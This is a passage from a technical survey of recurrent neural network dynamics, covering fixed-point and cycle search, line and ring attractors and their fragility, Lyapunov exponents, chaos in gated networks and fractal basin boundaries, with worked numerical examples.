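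An analyst can also be too strict in looking only for exact fixed points. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out that a network is trained on only finitely many steps, so training need not produce states that last for ever. The study let a navigating agent's network relax towards its attractors to find the states that represent the agent's position. Slow points were more informative than the true attractors, because too much relaxation let the network drift to fixed points that were irrelevant to the task, and the final states then gave worse estimates of position.

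### Exact lists for piecewise-linear networks

Rectified linear units replace negative numbers by zero, so the exact method for threshold-linear networks also works for networks built from them: assume which units are positive, solve the linear equations and check the signs. Take two units that inhibit each other:

h₁(t+1) = 0.5h₁ − max(h₂, 0) + 1

h₂(t+1) = 0.5h₂ − max(h₁, 0) + 1.

There are four possible sign patterns:

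| Assumed signs | Solution | Signs match? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + | (0.67, 0.67) | yes | saddle, eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5 |
| + − | (2, −2) | yes | stable fixed point |
| − + | (−2, 2) | yes | stable fixed point |
| − − | (2, 2) | no | no fixed point |

This method uses no tolerance or starting state, and it is certain to find every fixed point. The problem is again the amount of computation, because a network with N units has 2ᴺ sign patterns, or 1,048,576 for 20 units.

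Low-rank weights greatly reduce this computation. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) considers continuous-time networks whose weight matrix has rank R. At a fixed point, the state equals the weight matrix times the units' outputs, so it must lie in an R-dimensional space. For R = 2 this space is a plane, and each unit's threshold divides the plane along a line. The kth line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines and so adds at most k regions. Twenty lines therefore create at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211 regions, and the analyst has to solve only one system of two equations for each.

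In general, a network with N units and rank R has at most C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R) regions. With 1,000 units, this limit is about 500,000 for rank 2 but more than 8 × 10¹² for rank 5. The method is therefore practical for large networks only when the rank is very low. Ordinary training does not usually produce weights of exactly low rank, so the designer usually has to impose the low rank, as Pals and colleagues do when fitting networks to brain recordings.

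*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster search for networks of higher rank, called SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points). It starts with a random sign pattern and solves the corresponding linear system. If the solution has the assumed signs, it is a fixed point. Otherwise, SCYFI uses the solution's signs as the next pattern and solves again. In the two-unit example, starting from − − gives (2, 2), so the next pattern is + +, which gives the saddle. SCYFI starts again from a new random pattern after it finds a fixed point or reaches a set number of attempts.

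SCYFI can also find cycles. For a cycle of length k, it guesses k sign patterns, one for each state in the cycle, and solves for all the states together. An exhaustive search would try up to about 2ᴺᵏ combinations. In tests on two-unit networks, the number of combinations SCYFI tried before finding its first cycle grew only about linearly with k. Eisenmann and colleagues applied SCYFI to a network with 2²⁰ linear regions that they had trained to reproduce the voltage of a rodent neuron. SCYFI found a stable cycle of length 39, which corresponds to the neuron's spiking.

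Every fixed point or cycle that SCYFI returns is exact, but the list may be incomplete. With enough random restarts it will almost surely find them all, though this may take impractically long. The proofs about its speed hold only under special conditions on the weights. Pals and colleagues compared SCYFI with their own method on a network with 17 fixed points. When both methods were allowed to solve the same number of linear systems, SCYFI generally missed some of the 17. In other tests it failed to converge in the time available. They note that SCYFI can be faster in some cases, and that restricting it to the regions a low-rank network can reach greatly shrinks its search.

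Networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, need other methods. *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers* (Katz and Reggia, 2016) describes one that follows a curve from one fixed point to another. For a chosen direction c, the states that an update moves forwards or backwards along c, or leaves unchanged, generally form a curve called a directional fibre. Every fixed point is on this curve, whatever the choice of c, because an update leaves it unchanged.

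In the two-unit example, whether this method finds every fixed point depends on the direction c. With c = (1, −1), the fibre is a single line with two bends that passes through all three fixed points, (2, −2), (0.67, 0.67) and (−2, 2), so following it from any one of them finds the other two. With c = (1, 1.1), the fibre has two separate pieces, and following it from the saddle leads to (−2, 2) but not to (2, −2). An analyst who traces only one piece can therefore miss a memory, though trying several directions reduces the risk. Eisenmann and colleagues add that earlier numerical methods, including directional fibres, often scale poorly with the number of units and are not designed to find cycles.

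### Testing the explanation

Even a complete list of fixed points is only a hypothesis about how a network produces its outputs. One test is to build a simpler model from the list and compare its predictions with the network's behaviour. Sussillo and Barak did this for a 100-unit network that outputs the average of the last two input pulses. They replaced its update rule with the linear approximation at the nearest of 2,000 slow points, then gave both systems the same pulses. The approximation stored the new pulse accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but was worse at moving the previous pulse into second place, with an error of 0.074.

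Another test is to remove the proposed mechanism and see whether the predicted ability disappears. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, studied a gated network that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Earlier work had found that such networks add up evidence along a line of approximate fixed points. A running total does not depend on word order, but shuffling the words of each review reduced accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Adding up evidence therefore could not be the whole explanation, and the network was evidently also using phrases such as "not bad".

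They began with an artificial language in which "not" reverses the next four words and "extremely" doubles the next one. In a network trained on this language, both words pushed the state away from the line of fixed points, "not" for four steps and "extremely" for one. The eigenvalues at nearby fixed points suggested a mechanism, with one very fast-decaying eigenvalue associated with "extremely" and a complex pair associated with "not". Removing the component of the state that corresponded to either word's eigenvalues eliminated that word's effect on a later "bad".

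To find which words the Yelp network treated in this way, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the network's sensitivity to the next word. The words with the largest effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely". The states that followed these words lay mostly in a plane, with two directions accounting for 96.2 per cent of their variance. The effects faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. As in the two-bit pulse-memory networks, the mechanism lay outside the two main directions of the network's overall activity.

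If this explanation is correct, removing the directions should stop the network from handling modifiers but leave its running total intact. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed three such directions from the state after every word. In example reviews, "not" and "extremely" no longer had their usual effects, but the network still added up positive and negative words. Across the test set, accuracy fell by about as much as it did after shuffling. Removing three random directions had almost no effect, so the drop did not come just from disturbing the state.

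Two further predictions were about word position. The network's learned initial state lies in the part of the space that amplifies the words that follow, so words at the beginning of a review should count more. Removing the two main modifier directions from the initial state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews. Words near the end should also count more, because their temporary effect on the output has no time to fade. Adding 50 blank tokens to let it fade lowered test accuracy by 0.05 points, or 20 reviews. Both changes were in the predicted direction, but a net loss of 20 among about 40,000 test reviews is weak evidence, though the blank tokens lowered training accuracy by 0.2 points.

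Maheswaranathan and Sussillo also built a simple model from the explanation. It adds a fixed weight for each word, then adjusts the weights of words that follow a modifier or are near the beginning or end of the review. On unseen Yelp reviews, it reached 95.63 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.57 per cent for word weights alone and 95.84 per cent for the gated network. The adjustments closed about 90 per cent of the gap. This supports the explanation, but two models with similar accuracy can still disagree on individual reviews. The simple model also learned its weights from the data instead of copying them from the network. On a set of film reviews, it scored 90.75 per cent and the gated network 89.63 per cent, so it can't have been an exact reconstruction of the network in that case.

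Predictions based on fixed points were less accurate in a study of intent detection, which means deciding what a user wants from a short request. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained several kinds of network on requests with seven possible intents, such as playing music or getting the weather. Earlier work on text classification suggested that the networks' states should occupy six dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes. Depending on the size of the network, the states often occupied fewer, with no loss of accuracy.

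A search from more than 25,000 starting states, with zero input and a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, found three to five stable fixed points in each of the four networks examined, along with some saddles. Seven stable points might be expected, one for each intent. One of the lists contains 12 fixed points, but a complete list for such a network must have an odd number unless one of the points is exactly at a bifurcation, so at least one point is missing or is not really fixed.

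The networks nevertheless separated all seven intents. At the end of each test sentence, the state was in one of seven clusters, and each cluster pointed in almost the same direction as the readout weights for its intent, with an average cosine of about 0.96. This alignment is not strong evidence for a mechanism, because accurate networks with a linear readout tend to have it anyway. But the clusters show that the network's answer is read out before its state has settled, so its stable fixed points alone do not determine the answer.

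Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues did not run an intervention. One test would be to feed a network zero input for many steps after each sentence. If its only attractors are three stable fixed points, it should eventually stop distinguishing between some of the seven intents.

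## Checking whether a network holds a continuous memory

Isolated fixed points suit memories with a few possible values, such as the sign of the last pulse. Other tasks require remembering a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a running total or a compass direction. A continuous attractor is a line, ring or surface of neighbouring fixed points, and a network can store such a quantity as a position on it. Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, describe the ring as the natural choice for a direction and note that a surface with d dimensions stores d quantities.

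The brain can hold the eyes still at any angle, although the synaptic signals between its neurons last about 100 milliseconds at most. In an early argument for a continuous memory, *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, Seung (1996) reinterpreted existing recordings as evidence that the persistent patterns of activity form an attracting line of fixed points, which stores the eyes' horizontal position. Positive feedback has to replace exactly the activity that leaks away, and Seung argued that learning could tune the feedback that precisely.

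Two units are enough to build a line of fixed points. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example in continuous time. Taking steps of half a time unit and adding an input u turns it into

h₁(t+1) = 0.5h₁ + 0.5 max(1 − h₂ + u, 0)

h₂(t+1) = 0.5h₂ + 0.5 max(1 − h₁ − u, 0).

While both maxima are positive, each update makes the sum h₁ + h₂ equal to 1 and adds u to the difference h₁ − h₂. The difference is therefore a running total of the inputs, between −1 and 1. From (0.8, 0.2), an input of −0.4 moves the state to (0.6, 0.4), where it stays once the input ends. The Jacobian has an eigenvalue of 1 along the line h₁ + h₂ = 1 and 0 across it. The line as a whole is an attractor, but no single point on it is, because the state does not return after a push along the line.

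### A running total of sentiment

The best-known continuous memory in a trained language network is the line of approximate fixed points in sentiment classifiers. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Niru Maheswaranathan and four co-authors trained plain recurrent networks and three gated types, including the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). The training data were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 Yelp reviews, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews. They analysed the best network for each combination of network type and dataset.

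In the LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, a search with zero input returned about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve whose main direction matched the readout weights. When the network started from states it had visited on test reviews and received no further input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps.

The Jacobians at these points show how each word changes the total. A word x first displaces the state by Bx, where B is the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to the input. Only part of this displacement lasts. If λ is the eigenvalue closest to 1, with right eigenvector r and left eigenvector ℓ, the lasting part after k more steps is

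λᵏ (ℓ · Bx) r.

The vector r points along the line, and ℓ · Bx measures how far the word moves the state along it. In the two-unit network, ℓ takes the difference between the inputs to the two units, so an input that excites both equally has no lasting effect. In the LSTM, words such as "amazing" and "horrible" gave values of ℓ · Bx with opposite signs, and neutral words gave values near zero.

The slowest deviation decayed with a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two with time constants of about 100. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so the first word still has about 84 per cent of its effect along the slowest direction at the end of the review, and about 17 per cent along the next two.

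A simplified model's accuracy depends on how one simplifies the network. Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the LSTM's update with its linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The error was only about 10 per cent per step, but it accumulated, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained directly on the task was only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, and simply adding a fixed weight for each word came within two percentage points of the LSTM on Yelp. Adding up evidence is therefore enough to achieve most of the LSTM's accuracy.

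In the first study, adding up a weight for each word classified 88.53 per cent of the IMDB reviews correctly, more than any of the four recurrent networks. That ranking depends on training, because in the later study by Maheswaranathan and Sussillo an LSTM reached 91.59 per cent on IMDB and word weights reached 89.47. The plain recurrent network in that study, unlike the gated networks, lost no accuracy when the words were shuffled. Most of the networks in the first study had the same line attractor, but the plain network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

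### Why an exact line is so fragile

Replace the two cross-weights of −1 in the two-unit network with −p and −q, and the two biases of 1 with b₁ and b₂. Without input, fixed points with both units active satisfy

h₁ = b₁ − p h₂ and h₂ = b₂ − q h₁.

These equations describe the same line only if pq = 1 and b₁ = p b₂. A random change to the four numbers almost never preserves both equalities, and each way of breaking them damages the memory differently:

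- With p = q = 0.98, the difference between the units shrinks by 1 per cent per step, and every total decays to a single fixed point at which the units are equally active.
- With p = q = 1.02, the difference grows by 1 per cent per step until one unit falls silent. The network then has two stable fixed points and remembers only the sign of the total.
- With p = q = 1 and biases of 1.001 and 0.999, the total rises by 0.001 per step until it reaches the end of the line. The eigenvalue along the line is still exactly 1 during this drift.

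Mathematicians call a system structurally unstable if arbitrarily small changes to its equations can change its long-run behaviour in this way.

If an eigenvalue λ is slightly below 1, a fraction λᵗ of a deviation remains after t steps, which gives a time constant of 1/|ln λ|. This is about 100 steps for λ = 0.99 and about 1,000 for λ = 0.999. Only 37 per cent of the deviation remains after one time constant, so this is a generous measure of how long the network holds a memory. If the memory must retain 95 per cent of the deviation, it lasts 5 steps at λ = 0.99 and 51 at λ = 0.999. Retaining 95 per cent over 10,000 steps requires an eigenvalue of about 0.999995.

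*Model for a robust neural integrator* (Koulakov, Raghavachari and colleagues, 2002) applies to the eye-position circuit the equivalent rule that the drift time is roughly the feedback time divided by the relative error in the feedback strength. With a feedback time of 100 milliseconds, a 1 per cent error gives a drift time of 10 seconds. The paper concludes from the observed drift of the gaze that the brain would have to tune its synapses to better than 1 per cent.

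Rings of fixed points break in similar ways. When Ságodi and colleagues added random numbers to the weights of a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, its ring broke into between 2 and 12 isolated fixed points. The number depended on the direction of the weight change and stayed the same over a range of sizes. Some ring models are exact only for infinitely many neurons, so a finite network built from them has isolated fixed points even before its weights are changed.

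### The surface can outlast its fixed points

With p = q = 0.98, one update of the two-unit network still brings the state almost exactly onto a line, h₁ + h₂ = 1.01, and the state then moves slowly along it. The line remains, but only one of its fixed points is left. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this happens generally.

The theorem applies to a surface of fixed points in a continuous-time system with sufficiently smooth equations. The surface must be connected, closed and bounded. It must also attract nearby states at a definite rate, which means that everywhere on the surface, the eigenvalues for all directions off it have real parts below some fixed negative number. After any sufficiently small change to the equations, a nearby surface of the same shape still exists and attracts, though the theorem gives no threshold for how small the change must be.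 Trajectories on the new surface move slowly and can leave it only by crossing an edge. The kink in the max function violates the smoothness condition, so piecewise-linear networks must meet an additional condition, which the two-unit example does.

The speed on the surviving surface limits the memory error. Averaged over all starting points on the surface, the distance between the state at time t and its starting point is at most

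t × (the highest speed anywhere on the surface).

If a remembered direction drifts by at most 0.001 radians per step, the average error after 100 steps is at most 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. After about 3,100 steps the bound exceeds 180 degrees, the largest error possible on a ring, so it no longer limits the error. Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If the highest speed on an attracting slow surface is η, a change to the equations no larger than η turns the surface into an exact continuous attractor. The highest speed therefore also measures how far a network is from having an exact continuous attractor.

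The long-run error depends on whether a perturbation leaves the ring with alternating stable and unstable fixed points or turns it into a limit cycle. With eight evenly spaced stable points, a stored direction eventually moves by up to 22.5 degrees, and by 11.25 on average, which leaves three bits of information. On a limit cycle, the stored direction keeps turning, so its error eventually reaches 180 degrees. Only a readout that corrected for the elapsed time could still recover the original direction.

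### Measured drift in trained networks

Ságodi and colleagues trained networks either to track a heading by adding up angular velocities or to remember a target on a circle during a delay. They trained ten networks for each combination of five designs (three plain networks with different activation functions, the LSTM and the GRU) and three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units), adding noise to the state. All the solutions they found had a slow surface that matched the remembered variable. Most were rings with isolated fixed points, and a few contained limit cycles.

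After 256 steps, the length used in training, the average memory error was within the bound. Networks with similar errors at that point could differ greatly later, so a test at the training length would not have shown which networks had lasting memories. The long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points.

The experiments are weaker evidence that every network with a continuous memory must work this way. Training with noise favours attracting surfaces, and the linear readout excludes some alternatives, such as storing the quantity in oscillations. The analysis also selects slow states whose outputs lie near the target circle and fits a closed curve through them, so the method partly imposes the ring shape.

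In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both tasks with a network in which the drive to each unit is divided by a measure of overall activity. On the heading task, their LSTMs and GRUs mostly formed alternating stable fixed points and saddles. On the delay task, the new network's highest speed along its ring was on the order of 0.0001 to 0.001, so its state could move at most about 0.01 to 0.1 in 100 time units. The LSTMs and GRUs failed to learn the delay task, so this speed can't be compared directly with theirs.

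Gu and colleagues classify most fixed points in the delay task as marginal, meaning neither clearly stable nor clearly unstable, but this label depends on the tolerance of the test. On the heading task, they often found more saddles than stable points. The two kinds alternate on an attracting ring, so their numbers must be equal. The count is therefore incomplete, and some of the points classed as marginal are probably stable. The measured speed is better evidence of a usable memory than these labels.

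### Designs that need less tuning

Koulakov and colleagues avoid fine tuning by storing the quantity in small steps. Each unit in their model is bistable, and the memory is the number of active units. In simulations, changing the strength of the shared feedback by 8 per cent in either direction caused no drift, but it changed how far an input moved the total, so they had to adjust the input pulses.

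The number of fixed points needed for a given resolution grows quickly with the number of stored quantities. In *Emergence of robust memory manifolds*, Can and Krishnamurthy (2021) show that N fixed points give a resolution of about N^(−1/D) for D quantities. Ten thousand points therefore resolve one quantity to about one part in 10,000, but two quantities to only one part in 100 each. They also describe another mechanism, in which some units stay frozen at their current values while the rest settle around them. A small shift in the frozen values only shifts the resting state of the other units, so a true continuum of fixed points exists without exact tuning. Any leak in the frozen units would bring the drift back.

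Symmetry can also protect a memory. In the preprint *Symmetry, Defects, and Diffusion in Continuous-Memory Recurrent Networks*, Mo (2026) considers networks in which rotating the state and then updating gives the same result as updating and then rotating. In such a network, small differences in a stored angle neither grow nor shrink exponentially, even after any weight change that preserves the symmetry. The whole ring can still rotate, though. Pruning or rounding individual weights will also usually break the symmetry unless the architecture enforces it.

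Even an exact continuous attractor accumulates errors from noise, because nothing returns the network's state to its original position after noise moves it along the attractor. If independent noise moves a stored angle by about 0.01 radians per step, the typical error is 0.1 radians after 100 steps and 0.32 after 1,000. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, Mo's formula for the best possible local readout implies that doubling the radius of a ring halves the error in the angle.

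### Stating the claim and rechecking it

To be testable as a claim about memory, the statement that a network has a line attractor must include a drift rate, a time span and the input during that time. The Yelp LSTM's time constant of about 1,000 tokens is ample for a 175-word review, but by the end of a 5,000-word text, the first word would retain less than 1 per cent of its effect. That figure assumes zero input, whereas real text contains neutral words whose small effects can add up. An analyst can measure drift directly by starting the network at many points along the line, running it for the full time span on typical uninformative input, and recording the average and largest change in the decoded value.

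A claim established for one set of weights may not hold after fine-tuning, pruning or rounding. For example, the values p = 1.25, q = 0.8, b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.8 satisfy both equalities for the two-unit network. Rounding to multiples of 1/128 changes 0.8 to 0.796875 and leaves the other values unchanged. The eigenvalue along the line falls from 1 to 0.99902, so a permanent memory decays with a time constant of about 1,000 steps. Rounding both q and b₂ makes every stored value drift towards (1, 0), while rounding only q makes every value drift to the opposite end, (0, 0.8). Either drift would be barely detectable in a 20-step test.

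Weight changes of the same size can damage the memory by different amounts. Mo separates changes that act directly along the memory from those that reach it through other directions. A direct change of 0.01 shifts the eigenvalue by 0.01, which gives a time constant of about 100 steps. If deviations off the line halve at each step, couplings of 0.01 from the memory to the other directions and back shift the eigenvalue by only about 0.01²/0.5 = 0.0002, which gives a time constant of about 5,000 steps.

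Mo tested such predictions by making deliberately placed changes to the weights of trained networks. In 41 cases, the stored value came to rest at a fixed point during the run. The time this took had a correlation of 0.9996, on a logarithmic scale, with the half-life calculated from the altered weights. The changes were designed for the test, so the result does not show how often ordinary pruning or rounding damages a memory.

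Other changes left no fixed point on the ring, and the stored value drifted around it. The Lyapunov exponent along the ring is then zero, as it is for a perfect memory, because neighbouring values drift together. The recheck therefore has to measure the drift speed along the surface as well as the eigenvalues.

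## Measuring cycles, chaos and basin boundaries

The methods in the last two sections suit networks whose state comes to rest or nearly does. In other networks the state keeps moving, and we can learn little about the trajectory from the eigenvalues at any single state. Lyapunov exponents extend the eigenvalue test to the entire trajectory.

### Computing Lyapunov exponents

Let Jₖ be the Jacobian at step k of a run. A small deviation d becomes J₀d after one step, J₁J₀d after two and Jₜ₋₁…J₁J₀d after t. A network with n units has n Lyapunov exponents. The largest is the average growth per step of the logarithm of a typical deviation's length. The sum of the two largest gives the growth rate of a small area, the sum of the three largest gives that of a small volume, and so on.

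Multiplying the Jacobians directly soon fails because nearly every deviation turns towards the fastest-growing direction, and the computer's limited precision then cannot separate the other directions from it. The standard remedy, which *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) credits to Eckmann and Ruelle, is repeated QR factorisation. This splits a matrix into a matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and a matrix R, which has only zeros below its diagonal.

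1. Run the network until its state is on the attractor, and choose any starting Q.
2. Multiply Q by the Jacobian at the present state, and update the state.
3. Factor the product into a new Q and an R with positive diagonal entries.
4. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to a running total for that entry, then return to step 2.
5. At the end, divide each total by the number of steps.

This works because Q preserves lengths, so R contains all the stretching, and each diagonal entry of a product of the R matrices is the product of their corresponding diagonal entries.

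The two alternating linear maps from the section on changing inputs are a good test of the QR method. One sends (x, y) to (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y), the other sends it to (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y), and both have only the eigenvalue 0.5. Starting with the two axes as Q, the first diagonal entry of R is 0.5, 2.06, 2.12 and 2.12 over the first four steps, and the second is 0.5, 0.121, 0.118 and 0.118. The exponents are the logarithms of the values these entries settle at, ln 2.118 = 0.75 and ln 0.118 = −2.14. Averaging the logarithms of the eigenvalues would give −0.69 for both, wrongly implying that all perturbations shrink.

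The first factor in this example is misleading because Q has not yet turned towards the growing direction. For this reason, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott discard an initial period for Q as well as for the state in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020). They also note that factoring at every step is unnecessary as long as the columns stay distinguishable. In this example the exponents differ by 2.89, so the ratio between the largest and smallest stretch passes 10¹⁶, the limit of ordinary double precision, after about 13 steps. Their other checks include longer runs, a different starting Q, shorter gaps between factorisations and a direct comparison with two nearby trajectories.

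Durstewitz and colleagues give the usual interpretation of Lyapunov exponents. All are negative at a stable fixed point, the largest is zero on a limit cycle, and a positive one means chaos if the state stays within bounds. The alternating maps have a positive exponent but are not chaotic, because their state grows without limit.

In continuous time, a cycle has a zero exponent because two copies of the network at slightly different points on it stay the same time apart forever. If a network updates in steps and its cycle closes after a whole number of steps, the cycle is a finite set of separate points. No copy can then start slightly further along it, and the exponent need not be zero. With w = −2, for example, the one-unit network alternates between 0.958 and −0.958, and its exponent is about −1.8, the same as at the two stable fixed points for w = 2.

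| Long-run behaviour | Largest exponent in continuous time | Largest exponent in discrete steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable fixed point | negative | negative |
| Stable limit cycle | 0 | negative |
| Quasi-periodic motion | 0 | 0 |
| Chaotic attractor | positive | positive |

Quasi-periodic motion combines rhythms that never realign, so the state never repeats exactly, but nearby trajectories do not separate exponentially. Its largest Lyapunov exponent is zero, as is that of a continuous attractor. An analyst therefore also has to check whether the recorded states stop, repeat or fill a curve.

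When Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic, continuous-time network of 200 units to output a sine wave, its largest exponent became zero, matching the table. For an input-driven network, the same procedure uses the Jacobians along the driven trajectory, and the result applies only to that kind of input. A negative largest exponent means only that nearby copies of the network converge. Distant copies may settle into different responses, and Engelken and colleagues note that trained networks often have several such responses.

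### How far ahead one can predict

Suppose an analyst knows the state to within δ and can tolerate an error of Δ. While the error is small it grows roughly as δe^(λT), where λ is the largest exponent and T the number of steps. Setting this equal to Δ gives the prediction horizon

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

With λ = 0.1 per step and Δ = 0.1, a starting error of 10⁻⁷ allows a forecast of about 138 steps, and a starting error of 10⁻¹⁶ allows about 345. Measuring the starting state a billion times more precisely makes the forecast only two and a half times as long, because its length grows with the logarithm of the precision. Each further decimal digit adds ln(10)/λ steps, or about 23 here.

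Errors in the model can make even those digits unreliable. If an analyst's copy of the network runs on slightly different hardware or with rounded weights, each step adds an error ε. In the worst case, these errors accumulate over T steps to ε(e^(λT) − 1)/(e^λ − 1). At ε = 10⁻⁷, the total reaches 0.1 after about 116 steps, even if the copy starts from the exact state.

Long-run averages can be forecast even beyond the horizon for predicting individual states. In the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x), for example, the Lyapunov exponent is ln 2, so a starting error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to 0.1 in about 50 steps. Yet from almost every start between 0 and 1, the long-run average of x is 0.5, and x exceeds 0.9 on about 20 per cent of steps. An average over 10,000 steps typically lies within 0.004 of 0.5. Chaos makes these averages easier to predict because each trajectory quickly loses the influence of its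 start and visits all parts of the attractor in fixed proportions.

Durstewitz and colleagues recommend forecasting such long-run statistics in their own right, and compare models by their power spectra and the shape of their attractors. This works only if the proportions exist. Theorems guarantee that they do for certain classes of chaotic system, but it is usually unknown whether a given trained network belongs to one. If a network has several attractors, each has its own averages, so the analyst first needs to know which basin contains the state.

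### Chaos in gated networks

Gates can preserve a memory for many steps, but they don't rule out chaos. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, drew random weights for a two-unit LSTM, rounded them to whole numbers and ran the network without input. Its state settled on a fractal attractor. They started 100,000 copies within 10⁻⁷ of one state, and after 200 steps the copies had spread over essentially the whole attractor. Two copies that started on the attractor 10⁻⁷ apart visibly separated after about 50 steps, which suggests a Lyapunov exponent of roughly 0.3 per step.

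They also examined a 228-unit LSTM trained to predict words in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. With the input set to zero, copies of the network whose states started 10⁻⁷ apart diverged, and neither settled into a cycle within 1,600 steps. When the network received actual words, copies that started far apart converged after about 70 steps. Although this is only one model and a few trajectories, it shows that chaos at zero input can disappear when the network receives text.

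Laurent and von Brecht then designed a gated network that cannot be chaotic at zero input. Its update is

h(t+1) = θ · tanh(h(t)) + η · tanh(Wx(t)),

where the gates θ and η take values between 0 and 1, depend on the state and the input, and multiply each unit separately. Without input the second term vanishes. The states are bounded, so θ stays below some fixed number less than 1, and since |tanh(h)| ≤ |h|, every unit shrinks by at least that factor at each step. Zero is therefore the only attractor. On the Penn Treebank, this network reached a perplexity of 106.3, against 105.1 for an LSTM with about the same number of parameters, so competitive word prediction does not require chaos at zero input.

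The proof does not extend to other constant inputs. If a single unit has tanh(Wx) near 1, θ near 0 and η equal to the logistic function of 20h − 10, its update is almost exactly h(t+1) = 1/(1 + e^(10 − 20h(t))). This has stable states near 0 and near 1, so the unit stores a bit. With many units, the same settings produce an ordinary sigmoid network, which can be chaotic.

Engelken and colleagues computed all the Lyapunov exponents of random LSTMs with 200 units and no input. When they raised the bias of the forget gates, which makes the units retain more of their memory, the largest exponent fell and many others gathered near zero. The chaos weakened, but the dimension of the attractor rose. They calculated this dimension by adding the exponents from the largest downwards and counting how many were needed for the sum to reach zero. Under this measure, a weakly chaotic network can have a high-dimensional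 attractor. For example, one exponent of 0.01 followed by a series at −0.001 gives a dimension of 11, because ten slowly shrinking directions are needed to balance the growing one.

In continuous-time random tanh networks, by comparison, the dimension stayed below 10 per cent of the number of units. The threshold for chaos also depends on network size. The mean-field transition lies at a weight scale of 1, but Engelken and colleagues measured a median threshold of about 4 for 50 units and 1.1 for 10,000, and they found no chaotic regime in many small networks.

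Time-varying input usually suppresses chaos, and strong enough input removed it from their tanh networks, but gates can reverse this effect. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2020) analyses large random networks with two gates, one that sets how fast each unit changes and one that scales the signal it sends. Without biases, the second gate is half open at rest, which doubles the weight scale at which the silent state becomes unstable, from 1 to 2. In some regimes, however, a constant input pushes a stable network abruptly into strong chaos. In others, a stable fixed point coexists with long chaotic transients. A run that ended during such a transient would give a positive Lyapunov exponent even though the network eventually comes to rest.

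### When the boundary is fractal

When a network has several attractors, predicting which one it will reach requires knowing which side of a basin boundary its state is on. In the one-unit network, the boundary is a point. In Sussillo and Barak's three-bit memory, the basins are separated by surfaces that run through saddles. If the boundary is smooth, measuring the state ten times more precisely reduces the share of starting states whose outcome is uncertain to about a tenth of what it was.

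Some boundaries are fractal, with the basins interleaved at every scale. In a simple example, the state is a single number, and the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into fifths. A state in the second fifth moves above 1 and settles at a stable fixed point there, while a state in the fourth fifth moves below 0 and settles at another. The update stretches each remaining fifth over the whole interval, and the same rule applies at the next step. The graph of this map can be a continuous zigzag of straight lines, so a few rectified linear units that share a single number can implement it.

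After k steps, a share (3/5)ᵏ of the starting states is still undecided. These states form pieces of width 5⁻ᵏ, and every piece contains starts that lead to each attractor. An analyst who knows x only to within 5⁻ᵏ cannot predict the outcome for roughly that share. In terms of the precision ε, the unpredictable share is

f(ε) ≈ ε^α, with α = ln(5/3)/ln 5 ≈ 0.32.

The number α is the uncertainty exponent. In this example, knowing x to one part in a million leaves about 1 per cent of outcomes uncertain. Reducing that share tenfold requires knowing x 10^(1/α) times more precisely, or about 1,400 times here. If α were 0.1, it would require ten billion times more precision. In general, α is the number of dimensions of the state space minus the fractal dimension of the boundary, so a smooth boundary has α = 1.

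The sensitivity comes from an unstable chaotic set between the two attractors, so Lyapunov exponents computed on the attractors do not detect it. In the example, both attractors are stable fixed points with negative exponents, and the state leaves the undecided region after 2.5 steps on average.

To measure α, an analyst can draw random starting states, shift each by ε and find the fraction of shifted copies that reach a different attractor from the original. Plotting this fraction for several values of ε on logarithmic axes gives a line with slope α. The estimate holds only for the scales tested, because a boundary can look fractal at one scale and smooth at another.

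### Learning a function that vanishes on the boundary

If two attractors are known, bisection can find a point on the boundary between their basins along any path that joins them. The analyst runs the network from the path's midpoint, sees which attractor it reaches, and repeats the process on the half whose endpoints lead to different attractors. Twenty runs narrow the crossing to about a millionth of the path's length. Each search finds only one boundary point, and runs that start near the boundary take longer because the state stays near it before settling.

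Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a second neural network to represent the whole boundary. They look for a function ψ of the state that grows exponentially along every trajectory in continuous time:

dψ/dt = μψ, with μ > 0.

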